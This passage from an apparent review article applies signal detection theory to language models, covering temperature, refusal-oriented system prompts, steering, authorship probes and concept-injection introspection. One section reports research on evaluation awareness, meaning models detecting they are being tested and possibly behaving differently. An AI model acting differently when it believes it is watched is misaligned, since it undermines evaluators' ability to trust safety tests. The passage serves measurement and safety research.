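Only the false-alarm rate can now vary, so it determines both scores. In one version of the task, a small model, Gemma 3 12B, called all of its own words "internal", but it also called about half of the user's words "internal", labelling only 47.9% of them correctly. The formula gives it a d′ of 2.65, which looks like excellent discrimination. Ranjan and colleagues therefore say that d′ in this experiment reflects how conservatively the models responded, not how well they discriminated.

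The perfect hit rate could mean that a model easily recognises its own words or that it says "internal" by default. The second experiment separates these explanations better with a harder test, in which the models worked through a whole list of pairs before answering questions about their sources. Without feedback, most models had a d′ near zero, though Llama 3.3 70B averaged 2.01 with the shorter list. Each run of that list tested only five words of each kind, so the log-linear rule would cap d′ at 2.77, and the average is a rough guide to the true value.

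With feedback on whether its answers were right, Gemma 3 12B dropped to a d′ of −0.95, so it was distinguishing the sources but giving the wrong label. Llama 3.3 70B rose to 2.28 with feedback, but its confidence ratings became lower on correct answers than on wrong ones. So a good d′ for one kind of answer doesn't guarantee that another kind carries the same information.

### Does sampling temperature act as a criterion?

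Most chatbots do not always give the likeliest answer. They draw one at random, and a setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The model divides every logit by T before converting it to a probability, so when the choice is between "Yes" and "No":

P(Yes) = 1/(1 + e^(−m/T))

Sampling at temperature T is the same as adding a random number with a standard deviation of about 1.81T to the margin and answering "Yes" if the total is above zero. Temperature therefore produces criterion noise in a yes/no task. It doesn't change the margins, but it moves the observed d′ and c towards zero. In the example with averages 4 apart and a spread of 2, raising T from 0 to 1 would reduce d′ from 2 to about 1.5.

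Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested temperature in a different task, where models wrote their own answers to factual questions. He preregistered the prediction that temperature would shift the criterion but not sensitivity, as a change of payoffs does in people. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each answered 8,000 questions at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. Right answers counted as signal trials and wrong answers as noise trials. The decision variable was the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer, a measure of the model's confidence in its wording. The AUC therefore measures how well this confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

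The prediction failed. The AUC rose with temperature for every model on both sets of questions, by 0.071 to 0.146 overall, whereas Cacioli had allowed for a change of at most 0.016. The table gives the results for the larger set.

| Model | AUC at T = 0.1 | AUC at T = 2 | c at T = 0.1 | c at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.738 | 0.809 | −2.85 | −2.07 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.620 | 0.764 | −2.88 | −2.56 |
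| Llama 3 8B, base version | 0.751 | 0.857 | −2.51 | −1.43 |

Raising the temperature did not make the models more knowledgeable. The base version of Llama answered 59.2% of these questions correctly at the lowest temperature and 33.6% at the highest. As right answers became wrong, their questions moved from the signal group to the noise group. The new wrong answers probably contained unlikely words, which would give them low confidence scores and make them easy to tell from right ones. In human experiments, changing the payoff never changes which stimuli contained a tone, so the comparison between temperature and payoff fails here.

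The change in c is also hard to interpret. The models never had to accept or reject anything, so they made no decision that a criterion could describe. Cacioli sorted the confidence scores into bins whose edges he fixed at a temperature of 1, so c shifts whenever the scores as a whole rise or fall. The Müller-Lyer tails similarly shifted c without moving the criterion.

The decision variable, average log-probability, depends on both whether the answer is true and how natural the phrasing is to the model. Wrong answers written by a model itself were often at least as probable as correct answers from the answer key, giving a dₐ of about 0. The same correct answers gave a dₐ of 1.7 to 3.4 against randomly chosen wrong answers. The automatic scoring also marked many correct answers wrong, with a miss rate of 30.1% in a human check. Cacioli argues that this affects all temperatures equally because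 the same questions produce the same wordy answers, but that is hard to reconcile with his finding that temperature changes the answers.

The study gives clear evidence against the equal-variance model. The z-ROC slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, temperature and question set, and at a temperature of 1 it was 0.54 to 0.63 for the instruction-tuned models. With slopes like these, the conclusion can depend on the choice of measure. Cacioli compares the two versions of Llama at a temperature of 1 and finds similar values of dₐ (1.39 and 1.45) but different values of c. He infers that instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, mainly shifts the criterion. But the AUCs for the same data are 0.773 and 0.836, with confidence intervals that do not overlap. If the tuned model's distributions were normal, its dₐ of 1.39 would imply an AUC of 0.84 rather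 than 0.773, so they are evidently not normal. The AUC does not assume normality, and it suggests that sensitivity differed too.

### System prompts and refusals

A system prompt contains instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's request. Unlike temperature, it can change a model's behaviour while the items and their labels stay the same. Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts, nine for each of eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. For each priority, some prompts only named it, some gave conditions for applying it, and some added instructions for doubtful cases. Another language model labelled each reply as a refusal or one of five other kinds of response.

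The priority set in the prompt had a larger effect on c than on d′, accounting for 29% of the variation in c that remained after allowing for the other factors and 8% of that in d′. But these percentages reflect the consistency of the effect as well as its size. Average c rose by 0.25, from 0.30 with prompts that put refusal first to 0.55 with prompts that put answering first. Average d′ differed by a similar amount, 0.21, between prompts that asked for evidence (2.25) and prompts that put answering first (2.46). The shift in c went the same way in all 13 models, while the differences in d′ varied in direction.

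The comparison of vague and specific prompts is better evidence for a selective effect on c. As the prompts became more specific, c fell from 0.51 to 0.44 and then to 0.36, while d′ was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41. More specific prompts made the models more willing to refuse, but there was no sign that the models refused more accurately. Gupta and Tanwisuth did not test whether the differences in d′ were small enough to count as zero.

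Some of the variation in d′ could come from counting only refusals as "yes". A model that answers an unsafe request with a clarifying question or a safe alternative scores a miss, as if it had complied. Prompts that put clarification first raised the share of clarifying replies from 32.3% to 47.4%, so they could lower d′ for refusals even if the replies as a whole separated safe from unsafe requests just as well. The labels are also imperfect, as one human rater agreed with 72 of 105 labels. The published ROC curves are the ones each model's average d′ implies if variances are equal, so they cannot show whether the variances are equal.

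### Steering and retraining

Dong and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict a model's own "Yes" and "No" answers, regardless of whether they were correct. They then steered the model by adding a vector in the probe's direction to its activations, as in concept injection. They measured the effect on a benchmark for calling software tools, where a request that needs a tool counts as a signal and choosing to call one counts as a "yes".

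Steering lowered c in all five models in the main test. The change was large in Mistral-Small-24B (from 0.39 to −0.13) and negligible in phi-4 (from −0.30 to −0.33). For each model, the researchers considered only steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value, then picked the one with the lowest c, so we should not treat the combination of a stable d′ and a lower c as a discovery. At other strengths, d′ changed by more than 25%, and for one of the 16 models they tried, no strength met the condition. Only four of the 16 passed every check, including a comparison with random directions.

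Their retraining experiment is more convincing. They trained four unsteered models to reproduce the answer probabilities of steered copies of themselves. The researchers again chose steering strengths that kept sensitivity stable, but they checked this on their own tool questions, so AUC on other benchmarks did not influence the choice. On those benchmarks, c moved towards acting in every model, and every change in AUC was small enough to count as zero within a margin of ±0.02.

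The results for Qwen3-8B also show why the AUC was needed. If the z-ROC has slope s, lowering the criterion c by Δ should change d′ by 2Δ(s − 1)/(s + 1), even though the curve stays the same. The table compares this prediction with the observed change in d′.

| Benchmark | Fall in c | Slope (s) | Predicted change in d′ | Observed change in d′ | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestBench | 1.99 | 1.42 | +0.69 | +0.72 | −0.012 |
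| ACPBench | 0.82 | 0.91 | −0.08 | +0.16 | +0.001 |
| CaT-Bench | 0.59 | 0.80 | −0.13 | −0.14 | +0.001 |
| When2Tool | 0.58 | 1.15 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.004 |
| When2Call | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.008 |

On QuestBench, where models say whether a problem contains enough information to solve it, d′ rises a lot, but the slope predicts nearly all of that rise from a change of criterion. The rise is therefore little evidence that discrimination improved. For ACPBench, the prediction has the wrong sign, though d′ is imprecise there because the benchmark has only 170 questions.

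Before retraining, Qwen3-8B gave the higher margin to the question whose correct answer was "Yes" in 69% of 354 pairs like the hotplate pair. After retraining, it did so in 68% to 69%. Retraining raised both margins in every pair. Of the 189 pairs where the model had originally answered "No" to both questions, it now answered "Yes" to both in 98 and told the two apart in 50.

### What a change in c alone can validate

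Adding a constant to the logit for "Yes" is even simpler and has the same effect. Every margin rises by that constant, so c falls, but the AUC stays exactly the same because the order of the items does not change. Dong and colleagues chose the constant using 50 labelled examples, and it did at least as well as steering in 19 of 20 comparisons. This would work on any model, whatever its margins were based on.

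A manipulation that moves c and leaves the AUC unchanged therefore validates the scoring. It confirms that the measures separate a general readiness to say "yes" from the ordering of the items, so a change in refusals or tool calls should not be mistaken for a change in discrimination. But it does not test what the ordering depends on. For example, a model might refuse any request that contains more than a certain number of alarming words. If unsafe requests contain more such words on average, the model's d′ is above zero. A cautious system prompt might lower this threshold, which would shift c and leave the AUC unchanged, but the model would still not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that sound alarming.

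The design of the items can exclude some of these shortcuts. The same hotplate appears with both cold and hot food, so a model cannot answer correctly from the tool's name alone. A simple classifier that used only the words in the questions had an AUC of 0.498 on situations and tools it had not seen. This is good evidence that models must combine the tool with the state of the food to score above chance on these questions, but it doesn't show what they compute to do so.

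The criterion c is also ambiguous, because a reluctance to act looks the same as a preference for the word "No". Dong and colleagues distinguished the two by reversing the question and asking, for example, whether using the tool would be a mistake. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B mostly answered "No" both ways, so their apparent caution was a preference for the word. The other 12 models in this test stayed cautious after the researchers allowed for such a preference. Most of the shift in c from retraining also changed direction when they reversed the question. On two benchmarks without a "Yes" option, c moved only slightly, but still further than in models trained only to favour "Yes", so some of the effect was not a preference for a word.

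To validate d′, researchers need to show that it rises after a manipulation that should improve discrimination. Training on the correct answers comes closest to this. It raised accuracy on new tool questions by 17 to 24 percentage points, while training on shuffled answers lowered it. However, training on the correct answers also moved the criterion, and the gain in sensitivity did not carry over reliably to other benchmarks. Across 18 models, sensitivity on the tool questions correlated with d′ on three of four other benchmarks (0.67 to 0.70), but the correlation was 0.02 on the fourth. These results support d′ as a measure of how well a model's answers separate a given kind of item, but testing whether the answers depend on a particular internal state requires recording or altering that state.

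## Comparing an observer's answers with recordings from inside it

If we can record what happens inside an observer on each trial, we can calculate d′ from the recordings as well as from the answers. Neuroscientists made this comparison in monkeys long before anyone could make it in language models.

### Single nerve cells in monkeys

Tanner's early comparison was between nerve impulses from a cat's eye and answers from people. Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992) point out in *The Analysis of Visual Motion* that most later studies also combined recordings and answers from different times and conditions, and often from different species. Their study collected both on the same trials. Three rhesus monkeys watched flickering dots for two seconds at a time. Some dots moved together while the rest appeared at random, and the monkey reported the direction of motion, choosing between two opposites.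 Meanwhile, an electrode recorded from one nerve cell in area MT, a part of the visual cortex where most cells respond best to motion in a particular direction. The experimenters recorded from 216 cells and matched the size, speed and direction of the motion to each one.

To calculate d′ for a cell, we can treat its number of impulses as the internal response and motion in its preferred direction as the signal. *A neural basis for the spatial suppression of visual motion perception* takes this approach with cells in the same area. If a cell fires 30 times on average for its preferred direction and 24 times for the opposite one, with a standard deviation of 6 in both cases, its d′ is 1.

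*Neuronal correlates of a perceptual decision* (Newsome, Britten and Movshon, 1989) reported that most cells were at least as sensitive as the monkeys. In the 1992 experiments, most cells' sensitivity was very similar to the monkey's. A single cell could usually account for both the weakest motion the monkey could judge and how its performance improved as the motion got stronger.

This is surprising, because the monkey has many such cells and should do much better by combining them. If the responses of n equally sensitive cells have a correlation of r with each other across trials, averaging them gives:

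d′ of the average = d′ of one cell × √(n / [1 + (n − 1)r])

With 100 independent cells, d′ would be ten times as high as with one, but if the cells' activity had a correlation of 0.2, it would be only 2.2 times as high, and adding more cells would hardly help. Britten and colleagues concluded that the monkeys relied on a small number of independent signals, which could come from a few cells or from many cells with correlated activity. Noise at the decision stage would also lower the monkey's d′. The match in sensitivity therefore doesn't mean that the monkey based its answers on the one cell under the electrode.

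### Choice probability

Researchers calculate a cell's choice probability to find out whether its activity is related to the monkey's answers. They take trials with the same stimulus, such as dots with no overall motion, and sort the cell's impulse counts by the monkey's answer. The choice probability is the area under the ROC curve for the two sets of counts, which is the chance that the cell fired more on a randomly picked trial where the monkey chose the cell's preferred direction than on a randomly picked trial where it chose the other direction.

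*A neural correlate of perceptual segmentation in macaque middle temporal cortical area* describes choice probability as criterion-free. Keeping the stimulus constant also matters, because if the stimulus varies, the activity of any cell that responds to motion will correlate with the answers of a monkey that sees motion, even if the monkey never uses that cell.

Choice probabilities are usually modest. *Defining the V5/MT neuronal pool for perceptual decisions* reports averages of 0.64 and 0.62 for MT cells while monkeys judged which way a cylinder made of dots was rotating. A choice probability above 0.5 doesn't show that the cell influenced the answer. The monkey's attention or expectations might have affected both the cell's activity and the answer, or the decision might have altered the cell's activity.

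Researchers can test whether neural activity influences an observer's answers by changing that activity. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) electrically stimulated MT cells on half the trials while monkeys judged the direction of motion. Stimulation made the monkeys choose the cells' preferred direction more often and more quickly. This is much better evidence that MT activity contributes to the answers than matching sensitivities or choice probabilities.

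### Did a human or an AI write this text?

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, made a similar comparison in six openly available language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each model had a base version, trained mainly to predict text, and a post-trained version, trained further to act as an assistant. The models judged whether a human or an AI had written each German text. The texts were 300 chat messages (cut to their first 25 words), 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries. Students wrote the human chat messages for the study, so no model could have seen them in training.

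The models answered "KI" (AI) or "Mensch" (human). Laubrock treated AI texts as signals and used the margin between the two answers, averaged over both orders of the answer options. Sensitivity came from the area under the ROC curve:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

This is the earlier formula for the AUC under the equal-variance model, solved for d′. Laubrock also trained linear probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, and tested them on texts from sources outside the probes' training data. The table compares the probes two-thirds of the way through the layers with the answers that the base and post-trained versions gave to the same prompt.

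| | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes (median d′) | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |
| Gemma 3 4B, answers | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B, answers | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B, answers | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B, answers | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
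| Apertus 1.5 8B, answers | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B, answers | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

The probes separated the texts well in every model, but most of the answers were near or below chance. Post-training lowered d′ in 14 of the 18 comparisons, and the average fall across the six model families was 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). With two other versions of the prompt included, the average fall was 0.29. Individual results depended heavily on the wording, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a fall with all three prompts. The average decline is well supported, but we can't assume it for a particular model and kind of text.

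### Why a criterion cannot explain these scores

In 23 of the 36 combinations of model version and corpus, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. An extreme criterion could explain this, because a model that almost always answers "human" may still give AI texts slightly higher margins. Larger commercial models in Laubrock's pilot work behaved this way. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled at most 16% of the AI-written chat messages as AI, but its confidence ratings still separated AI-written from human-written messages with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt.

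A bias towards "human" can't explain the negative scores in the table. Post-trained Qwen3 has a d′ of −1.01 for newspaper segments, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.24. If we pick an AI segment and a human segment at random, the human segment has the higher margin for "AI" about 76% of the time. The bias lowers both margins by the same amount, so it can't change which is higher.

This argument relies on calculating d′ from the margins. When the variances are unequal, a d′ based on one hit rate and one false-alarm rate can be negative just because of where the criterion is.

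Laubrock also changed the criterion by telling the models that 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Where the answers varied enough for the criterion to move freely, c shifted towards "AI" at the higher percentage in all 14 comparisons, while d′ changed reliably in only 3. An ideal observer would raise every margin by ln 16, or 2.77, when the percentage rose from 20% to 80%. The base models raised theirs by 6% to 51% of that amount; people also adjust too little. Five of the six post-trained models raised theirs by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount, partly because their margins were more extreme in general.

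### What a probe's score establishes

A successful probe shows that the information is in the activations, but the model may not use it. Suppose a layer computes two numbers. The first is high for AI texts, but the model's answer depends only on the second. A probe could classify every text correctly from the first number, even if the model answered at chance.

Probes also have an advantage over the models because they are trained on texts with the correct labels. When Laubrock put 16 labelled examples in the prompt, d′ rose reliably in 8 of 11 tests with chat messages and 4 of 6 with textbook summaries. So part of the gap between probes and answers arose because the models lacked information about which features went with which label. The examples did not remove the difference due to post-training, though. With 16 examples each, the post-trained version still scored lower than its base version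 in all five comparisons.

A high score may also reflect something simpler than the property the researcher intended to measure. Laubrock therefore trained classifiers on the words in the texts, without using a language model. The classifiers' d′ for chat messages was 1.73, higher than the probes' median, and they separated the other two kinds of text almost perfectly. The probes may therefore have detected little more than vocabulary and style. This undermines any claim that the models had a general concept of AI authorship, though not the finding that they had usable information.

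Another check was to shuffle the labels and retrain the probes. The average AUC then fell to 0.50, so the probes had not succeeded by memorising their training texts. This check can't reveal whether a probe has learned a correlate of the label, such as text length, because shuffling breaks that relation too.

Testing a probe on new kinds of data is more revealing. When Laubrock applied probes trained on newspaper segments to chat messages, d′ was about −0.5 in the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, because the features that distinguished AI-written news tended to appear in human-written chat. Probes trained on chat messages did better on news, but their d′ was only 0.37 to 0.87. A probe for "authorship" therefore depends heavily on its training texts.

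This also suggests that the models may have scored negatively because they apply the same rule to every text, and that rule works for some kinds of text but fails for others. After post-training, most of the models treated long words, adjectives, nouns and hard-to-read sentences as signs of AI authorship, but in these chat messages those features were more typical of the students. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing, though this can't be tested directly with the data.

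### Negated statements

Laubrock's German texts are confidential or under copyright, so other researchers can't repeat the authorship experiments exactly. The study also included a task with public data, in which models judged whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true or false. The task used 748 pairs of true and false statements, which limits d′ to 4.54, and probes reached this maximum in all six base models.

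| Model | d′ of base model's answers | d′ of post-trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Here post-training fixed the answers of the four base models that had answered poorly. (The two Gemma base models gave less than a third of their probability to "True" and "False" combined, so their scores are less reliable.) In OLMo 2 and Apertus, the fix happened during supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example conversations.

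A probe trained on statements without "not" had a d′ of −1.28 on the negated statements in the OLMo 2 base model and −1.43 in the Apertus base model. It seems to have detected whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not". The base models may have made their original errors because their answers relied on the same information, but Laubrock did not test this statement by statement.

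On a more varied set of facts without negation, the base model of OLMo 2 had a d′ of 1.79 from its answers and 2.15 from the probe. Post-training therefore had little unused information to bring into the answers, and they hardly changed. Only the probe scores distinguish this case from the negated statements, where the same model had the information but used little of it in its answers.

### Swapping activations between two versions of a model

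Probes can't show what changed the answers, so Laubrock used activation patching. This means running one version of a model on a prompt, saving its activations at one layer, and inserting some of them into the other version while it processes the same prompt. If the answers change, the inserted activations must have affected them.

A language model computes separate activations for each position in the prompt, and each position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. In the main experiment, the question came after the text, so information about the text had to reach the answer through the positions that followed the text, which contained the question and the word "Antwort" (answer).

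For textbook summaries, the Apertus base model had a d′ of 0.43, and the version after supervised fine-tuning had a d′ of −0.04. At layer 16 of 32, replacing the base model's activations for the text with the fine-tuned model's left the base model's d′ at 0.43, but replacing its activations for the question lowered d′ to −0.42. Inserting the base model's activations for the question into the fine-tuned model raised that model's d′ to 0.41. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. By the middle of the network, the versions differed in how they processed the question, while their activations for the text were interchangeable.

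Post-training seems to change how a model represents text in the earlier layers, as well as how it uses that representation. In Apertus, swapping the text activations at layers 2 to 12 transferred 22% to 46% of the difference to the base model. For negated statements in OLMo 2, inserting the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement transferred 82% of the repair at layer 12. By layer 16, the activations after the statement carried 97% of it. Fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represented the statement, and this change then reached the later positions.

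The method also has limits. Swapping the text activations at layer 16 may have no effect because earlier layers have already copied the relevant information from the text to later positions. Combining layers from two versions of a model can also produce behaviour that neither version shows alone. When Laubrock joined the first eight layers of the fine-tuned Apertus to the remaining layers of the base model, d′ was −0.50, lower than in either original.

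### Changing the training data

Laubrock then tested whether training could change the answers without changing the representation of the text. All versions of the OLMo 2 base model were trained on the same 20,000 conversations. Some were also trained on about 2,000 judgments of news articles, with labels that were correct, random, or based on a stereotype that called the more formal articles AI-written. Another version was trained to judge only the articles' topics. The table gives each version's average d′ over three training runs.

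| Test texts | No judgments | Correct labels | Formality labels | Random labels | Topic judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New articles like those in training | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers about news and textbooks, including texts from AI models that had not written any of the training articles, but it pushed the answers about chat messages below chance. A probe trained on the same model's activations for chat messages still had a d′ of 1.32, close to the base model's 1.42. The activations still contained the information, but the model had learned to rely on features that led to wrong answers for chat.

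To check this explanation, Laubrock trained a probe in the original base model on news articles and applied it to each chat message. The probe's scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the model trained on correct labels, but at only 0.04 with those of the model trained on random labels. The first correlation was almost as strong within human messages alone and within AI messages alone, so it did not arise just because both measures tended to separate the two groups. Classifiers based on words or short strings of letters predicted the answers less well (0.32 and 0.43), and controlling for their scores barely weakened the probe's relation to the answers. This is good evidence that training had connected the answers to something the base model already represented.

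The experiment shows that a small amount of training can determine how a model uses its information, but it doesn't explain why the developers' own post-training made OLMo 2 worse at judging news and textbooks. Training on the 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce that decline, perhaps because the developers had used about 940,000. Laubrock searched those conversations and found 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. This difference would fit the opposite effects of post-training on the two tasks, although many other features of the data could also be responsible.

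### Does a model register that it is in a test?

Safety researchers face a similar problem with evaluation awareness, which is when a model detects that it is being tested. If the model then behaves differently, the test is a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) measured this awareness in six openly available models using probes, the models' own statements, and steering.

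The probe was built from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in their framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The average difference in activations within these pairs gave a direction for each layer. At the best layer, this direction separated real user requests from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark, with an AUC above 0.7 in every model, which corresponds to a d′ above about 0.74. Random directions gave AUCs near 0.5.

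The result is weaker than it sounds, because it comes from the best of dozens of layers and the AUC was below 0.5 at several others. Matching the prompts in each pair makes the direction less likely to reflect style or length, but the user requests and benchmark questions in the test differed in both. In one model, Nemotron3-49B, averaging over all the words in the prompt gave an AUC of about 0.3 in the middle layers. In those layers, the direction that indicated a test for two other benchmarks indicated ordinary use for MASK, so a researcher who relied on that probe could reach the opposite conclusion by changing the benchmark.

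The models themselves rarely mentioned being in a test. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 replies to MASK questions from each model, and another language model scored them from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (changing the answer because of the test). Between 93.9% and 99.8% of each model's replies scored 0. All the questions came from a benchmark, so these figures give something like a hit rate but no false-alarm rate. We therefore can't tell whether the models were unable to recognise a test or could recognise one but tended not to mention it.

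The scoring model also has a criterion. It gave positive scores to 57% to 67% of replies from post-trained Olmo 3 models when it used a scale from 0 to 100 and looser instructions, compared with about 3% to 6% on the original scale. Most of the additional replies scored as positive that Heidari and colleagues examined discussed the role or instructions in the prompt. Only 4 of the 80 replies that scored 0 on the original scale and at least 75 on the looser one explicitly mentioned a test. The original scale therefore seems to be the better measure of what the models stated.

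The probe's scores were barely related to these statements. Across all models and layers, the rank correlation was never stronger than 0.19, and random directions gave correlations about as strong. Heidari and colleagues conclude that a model can represent the difference between a test and ordinary use even if that representation doesn't predict what the model will say. That may be right, but the comparison makes a strong correlation hard to find. All the prompts came from the same benchmark, so they lacked the difference that the probe had detected. The statements also rarely scored above zero. If only 5% did, a probe that ranked all of them above the rest would still have a correlation of only 0.38.

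Heidari and colleagues also steered four of the models by adding the probe's direction to their activations as they replied. Steering towards "test" raised the average score by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The effect was irregular in Qwen3-32B, which sometimes returned empty replies. Steering away from "test" did not consistently lower the scores, but they were already close to zero.

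These results show that the direction can influence a model's statements about being tested, but not that its ordinary statements depend on the direction. A vector made from prompts about evaluators might simply make words about evaluation more likely, regardless of what the model had represented about its situation. To test for dependence, researchers would need to find unsteered replies that mention a test, remove the direction from the model's activations, and see whether the mention disappears.

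## Whether a model's "yes" reports a change inside it

Steering a model towards "test" can make it mention tests more often, but researchers in that experiment did not ask the model whether anything inside it had changed. In concept-injection experiments they do ask, and sham trials give a false-alarm rate. However, the injected vector may push the model towards "yes" even if nothing in the model registers the injection. This complicates what otherwise looks like an ideal use of d′, since we know what happened inside the model on each trial.

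### The original experiment

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested nine Claude models made by his employer, Anthropic. To make a vector for a word such as "bread", he asked the model to tell him about bread, recorded its activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. He then multiplied the vector by a strength of 1, 2, 4 or 8 and added it to the activations at one layer, from just before the question through the model's reply.

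According to the prompt, a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and would do so on half the trials. The model had to say whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Another model graded the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to claim detection before naming the right concept, because a model that wrote "bread" first could infer from its own output that something was wrong.

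Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. The publicly released models made no false alarms in 100 sham trials. Some versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests made many false alarms. Base models did too, and their successes never outnumbered their false alarms.

If we take 20% as 10 successes in 50 trials, the log-linear rule gives Opus 4.1 a d′ of about 1.76 and a c of about 1.70. The d′ is imprecise, because zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, which would reduce d′ to about 1.0. The estimate also comes from the best combination of layer and strength. However, trials on which the model said "yes" but named the wrong concept don't count as successes.

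Lindsey asked a yes/no question because a model could name the concept just because it had an impulse to say the word. He argues that to answer "yes", the model must also have represented the fact that it had this impulse. He acknowledges that the evidence for this extra step is indirect.

### How a push towards "yes" imitates detection

A tone changes a listener's internal response but not the criterion. In concept injection, the vector changes the same activations that produce the answer, so it could raise the margin between "Yes" and "No" as a lower criterion would, but only on injection trials. Sham trials can't rule this out because they measure how often the undisturbed model says "yes", not how often the disturbed model would say "yes" regardless of the question.

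Hit and false-alarm rates put a lower bound on how much the internal states differ, but this doesn't help show whether a model's "yes" reports a change inside it, because the experimenter made those states differ.

Suppose a model's margins have a standard deviation of 2, and injection adds 4 to every margin, whatever the question. Nothing in this model detects injections.

| Question | Average margin without injection | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Apparent d′ |
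|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −4 | 2.3% | 50% | 2.0 |
| A false claim with the same starting margin | −4 | 2.3% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Can humans breathe underwater? | −12 | About 0% | 0.003% | Too few "yes" answers to estimate |

The d′ of 2.0 wrongly suggests good detection of injected thoughts. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), calculated from the margins, would not reveal the error, because it is also high, at 0.92. A change of criterion that applies to both kinds of trial does not affect the AUC, but the push towards "yes" applies only to injection trials.

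The false claim does expose the error, because injection makes the model accept it just as often. The question about breathing underwater fails as a control if we look only at the answers. The model starts so far from "yes" that a push of 4 has no visible effect, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that there was no push. To use such a question, we have to compare the margins themselves:

net signal = (rise in margin on the injection question) − (rise in margin on the control question)

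In the example, the difference is 4 − 4 = 0. If the margin had risen by 6 on the injection question and 4 on the control, the apparent d′ would be 3, but only 2 of that 6, which corresponds to a d′ of 1, would be specific to the injection question. The subtraction assumes that a general push adds the same amount to both margins.

### Control questions with an obvious answer

Lindsey checked for this problem by injecting the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater or whether the model gets tired. Injection did not increase the rate of "yes" answers. This rules out a very strong general push toward "yes", but a moderate one could have gone unnoticed if the models were far from answering "yes" to begin with.

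He also asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment. The model said "yes" on 20% of sham trials, so even a small bias towards "yes" would show in the rate. Injection raised the rate to 42%, a d′ of 0.64, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised an injection. The other "yes" answers may have been poor descriptions of a real change, or the injection may just have made "yes" more likely.

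In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added the vector to the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an openly available model, only while the model processed an exchange that came before the question. When it answered the question, the model could still use stored results from that exchange, but the researchers were no longer altering its activations. They recorded the probability of "yes" directly instead of collecting replies.

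With a bare prompt, injection raised this probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%. With a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. If we treat these probabilities as false-alarm and hit rates, d′ was 0.13 with the bare prompt and 2.15 with the document.

The rise of 39.1 percentage points was the largest for any question about injection in this comparison. Answers to questions with an obvious "yes" or "no" moved by less than 0.2 points. Answers moved by up to 8.0 points on matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and by up to 25.8 points on confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids. With some of the documents, answers to the confusing questions moved more than answers to the question about injection.

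The figures for opinion questions are the most informative. Going from 0.8% to 39.9% requires the margin to rise by about 4.4. The same rise would take a question from 50% to nearly 99%, but the opinion questions started near 50% on average and moved by no more than 8 points. An equal push on every question therefore can't explain the result, unless opposite changes on different opinion questions cancelled out. The confusing questions show that injection can still change answers that have nothing to do with introspection, and nobody has explained why those questions moved so much more than the opinion questions.

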